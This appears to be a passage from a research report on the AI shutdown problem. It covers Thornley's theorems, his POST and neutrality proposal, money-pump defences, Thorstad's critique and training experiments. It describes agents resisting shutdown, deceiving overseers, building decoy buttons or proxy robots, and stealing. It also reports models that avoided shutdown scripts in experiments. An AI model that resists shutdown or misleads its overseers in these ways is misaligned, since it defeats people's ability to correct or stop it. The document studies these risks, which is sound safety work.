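In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts before it is shut down, either early or late. For a given shutdown time, it prefers more facts to fewer. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of an early result and a late one. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one of the shutdown times, so it may have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

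The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to change when it shuts down. It adds the condition that two histories are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time. It also assumes that the agent is somewhat patient. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down immediately after today's work or after an idle day. It must then prefer 101 facts and shutdown after two days to 50 facts and shutdown after one, so it will give up 50 facts today to delay its shutdown. A more patient agent would give up even more, but designers want patient agents because they are more useful.

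| Theorem | Does it assume independence? | Does it cover the agent with r(p) = p²? |
|---|---|---|
| First: agents act on their preferences about the button | no, but it assumes Better Chances | not in general |
| Second: useful agents usually care when they shut down | no | yes |
| Third: patient agents pay to change when they shut down | no | yes, if the agent is patient |

An agent that judges prospects by their risk-weighted utility or by their worst expected value gives each one a single number, so its preferences are complete and transitive. An unusual attitude to risk or ambiguity therefore doesn't solve the shutdown problem by itself.

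A designer has to give up some other condition. Utility indifference gives up Option Set Independence, because the correction changes with the agent's options. Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button would give up another condition, but Thornley doubts that developers could rely on this approach. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead its overseers, build a decoy button or get another machine to act for it. It might also interfere despite its dislike if the stakes were high enough.

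### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley proposes giving up completeness, so that an agent can lack a preference between two options without finding them exactly equal. Thornley's online essay *The Shutdown Problem* compares two cases. Someone choosing between identical envelopes that each hold three dollar bills will prefer whichever one gains a fourth. Someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown may still be torn if one salary rises by a dollar. Thornley calls the second attitude a *preferential gap*.

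He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent may prefer a long life with three paperclips to an equally long one with two. But it has no preference between a long life and a short one, however many paperclips each contains.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. A POST-agent need not decide at random whether to resist shutdown, because real choices are between probabilities of different outcomes. Resisting might leave a 1% chance of early shutdown, while allowing it might leave a 99% chance. Both shorter and longer runs are possible under either option, so the agent may have a preference between the two options.

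Thornley argues that a competent agent will always face choices of this kind. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could change its mind, and it might bet everything it had against that length for no gain.

The argument that a POST-agent will allow shutdown has three steps:

1. With some further conditions, the lack of preference extends from individual lives to gambles that have no possible lengths in common.
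2. A competent agent won't pay to shift probability between results if it has no preference between them. Someone who has no preference among the ice-cream flavours on a prize wheel won't pay a dollar to bias the spin.
3. So the agent won't pay to shift probability between different lengths. Thornley calls this property *neutrality*.

Suppose two options have the same possible lengths. If option A is at least as good as option B given each length, and better given at least one, a neutral agent chooses A, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants only paperclips has the option to give up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely.

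| Option | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent maximising expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because allowing it gives one more paperclip whether shutdown is early or late.

Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better if shutdown is early and another is better if it is late. Thornley therefore adds conditions that put the utilities for different lengths on a common scale, and proves that the agent chooses the option with the highest

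Σ (expected utility of the option, given length l),

where the sum covers every possible length. An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but this agent does not. It behaves as though it were certain that it couldn't affect when it would shut down, though it can still have accurate beliefs about this.

The agent can still make long-term plans. Suppose it can earn $1 today and nothing tomorrow, or invest and earn nothing today and $3 tomorrow. If it shuts down before tomorrow, these options earn $1 and $0 respectively. If it shuts down later, they earn $1 and $3. Adding each option's earnings across the two cases gives $2 for the first and $3 for the second, so the agent invests.

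The agent never resists shutdown if, for each possible length of time before shutdown, resisting would leave it with less of what it values. Thornley thinks this is almost always so, because resisting uses time, energy and computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. In exceptional cases, an agent might still block shutdown, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site was convenient. He therefore recommends several separate ways to shut the agent down.

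A harder exception arises if surviving an attempt to resist shutdown would be evidence that the agent is powerful. The agent might then expect to make 10 paperclips if it resists and is shut down late, but only three if it is shut down late without resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put few resources into resisting and would be unlikely to succeed. In his example, resisting raises the chance of late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%.

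### Protecting the gaps from money pumps

An agent with incomplete preferences is open to a simple money pump. Suppose someone has mint ice cream with chocolate chips and has no preference between it and pistachio, so they might exchange it for pistachio. If they also have no preference between pistachio and plain mint, they might then exchange the pistachio for plain mint, which is worse than what they started with. Critics argue that a capable agent would complete its preferences to avoid such losses, and a POST-agent that did this might begin to care about when it shuts down.

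Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such losses by resolute choice. He argues that even if critics are right to call this irrational, a designer only needs to know whether an agent can do it.

In 2023 Sami Petersen proposed a choice rule, also dependent on history, for agents with incomplete preferences. Put simply, when an agent's present preferences leave several options open, it turns down any that is worse than something it could have had earlier. Someone who has traded chocolate-chip mint for pistachio would therefore refuse plain mint.

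Both rules give up consequentialism, since the same person might accept plain mint if they had never had the chocolate chips. But a resolute agent may have to do something it now likes less than the alternative, whereas Petersen's rule only narrows down options that the agent already finds acceptable. Gustafsson's complaint that a resolute agent acts against its present preference therefore doesn't apply to Petersen's rule. The rule can't help the risk-weighted agent in the shutdown tree, because after the press that agent strictly prefers to resist, so there is no gap in its preferences for the rule to settle.

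### A neutral agent's own change of mind

The difference between the two rules matters because neutral agents violate independence. Thornley shows this with a version of managing the news. An agent will earn $1 on each of its first two days. On the first day, it learns whether the third day would bring $3 or nothing, which are equally likely. If the news is bad, it will run through the third day. If the news is good, there is an 80% chance that it will shut down before the third day.

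The agent can build a robot in advance to resist shutdown on its behalf after good news, which cuts that chance to 20%. If shutdown is early, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown is late, it earns an average of $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot raises the share of late cases that are good. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free.

In a variation made for this report, there is no robot. After good news, the agent can pay 10 cents to resist, with the same effect on its chances.

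| Option | Earnings if shutdown is early | Average earnings if shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset: plan to allow | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| At the outset: plan to resist after good news | 1.90 | 3.29 | 5.19 |
| After good news: allow | 2.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| After good news: resist | 1.90 | 4.90 | 6.80 |

The agent plans to resist shutdown but then prefers to allow it, the reverse of the naive agent's change of mind in the shutdown tree. Here the operators are safe only if the agent abandons its plan, and a fully resolute agent would carry it out.

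Thornley says that a neutral agent can manage the news only if it can bind itself or another machine. This is true of an agent that chooses afresh after the news, but a resolute agent doesn't need to bind itself. His defence against money pumps could therefore undermine his defence against managing the news if designers made the agent resolute about every plan. Petersen's narrower rule avoids this problem. After good news the agent strictly prefers to allow shutdown, so the rule doesn't apply.

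The agent might still pay to bind itself or rewrite its preferences, as other agents that violate independence do. Thornley accepts this concern but replies that developers can make doing so expensive. In his example, the agent won't build the robot if building it costs $1.

He adds that a neutral agent would choose the cheapest method available, even if its overseers were almost certain to notice. In another version of the example, the agent chooses a robot that costs 50 cents less, even though this raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 1% to 99%. These replies are plausible, but they depend on what binding costs and what overseers can see, and the proof of neutrality doesn't guarantee either.

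### What neutrality costs

Ignoring the probability of shutdown can make an agent reckless. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn $1 for its user by working honestly or get $2 by stealing. It will earn another $100 if it is still running the next day. The chance that it shuts down before then is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so working earns about $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But whichever time it shuts down, stealing earns a dollar more, so a neutral agent steals.

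Thornley replies that the agent won't stop its operators from shutting it down and retraining it. The operators could teach it to dislike theft, for example, so that it valued stealing less than working given either shutdown time. This is reassuring if a mistake is small, but less so if the agent could do irreversible damage before anyone pressed the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the proposal gives up too much performance. He compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they went to prison, they would be richer for not having paid. This person overlooks that paying makes prison less likely. Thornley had answered a similar objection by pointing out that a POST-agent has no preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't overlooking anything it cares about. This defends the agent's consistency,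 but its user may still care how long it runs.

The loss is limited, because neutrality applies only to shutdown by the operators' signal. In another of Thornley's examples, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road immediately, with a 50% chance that a car will disable it, or wait and lose one step of work. It expects to complete two units of work if it crosses and three if it waits, so it waits.

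Thorstad also questions whether the problem is hard enough to justify the drawbacks. In his view, Thornley's First Theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone asks it to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent may learn from a request to shut down that continuing would be disastrous, or it may care about respecting the request.

News that people expect a disaster gives an agent a reason to stop only if it cares about the disaster or about people's wishes. Thornley designed his proposal for agents that training has left with the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that training may produce agents that don't always do what people want, but he argues that this is far from showing that they would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe.

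Thorstad also thinks experiments offer little support for that fear. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of trials while working through maths problems. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad adds that none of the tasks could have caused serious harm.

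### Training for neutrality

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and his co-authors give them less reward if they repeatedly choose lives of the same length. The agents can't see or remember the lengths they chose before, so they can't alternate. Their best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible for that length.

According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this method in 2026 on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. An agent can make its life longer by moving onto a button. The researchers scored the agents on two measures:

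- **Neutrality** is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0. An agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that splits its choices 90:10 scores 0.47.
- **Usefulness** is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of the most it could expect to collect in a life of the length it has chosen.

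The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both. But an agent can have a high usefulness score without collecting many coins. If a short life allows one coin and a long life allows 100, an agent that chooses between them at random and collects every coin it can has a perfect usefulness score, but averages only 50.5 coins. An agent that always extends its life collects 100. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise this difference.

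The scores also measure a simpler behaviour than the one an overseer would rely on. In the grid worlds, the agents choose how long they run before shutdown. A deployed agent would usually be able to change only the odds of an early shutdown, at some cost, and Thornley's argument works only if the agent refuses to pay. He expects ordinary training to teach this refusal, because users don't want an agent to spend their money on shifting the odds between results the users like equally. But a user who wants the agent to keep working would have a reason to reward it for paying.
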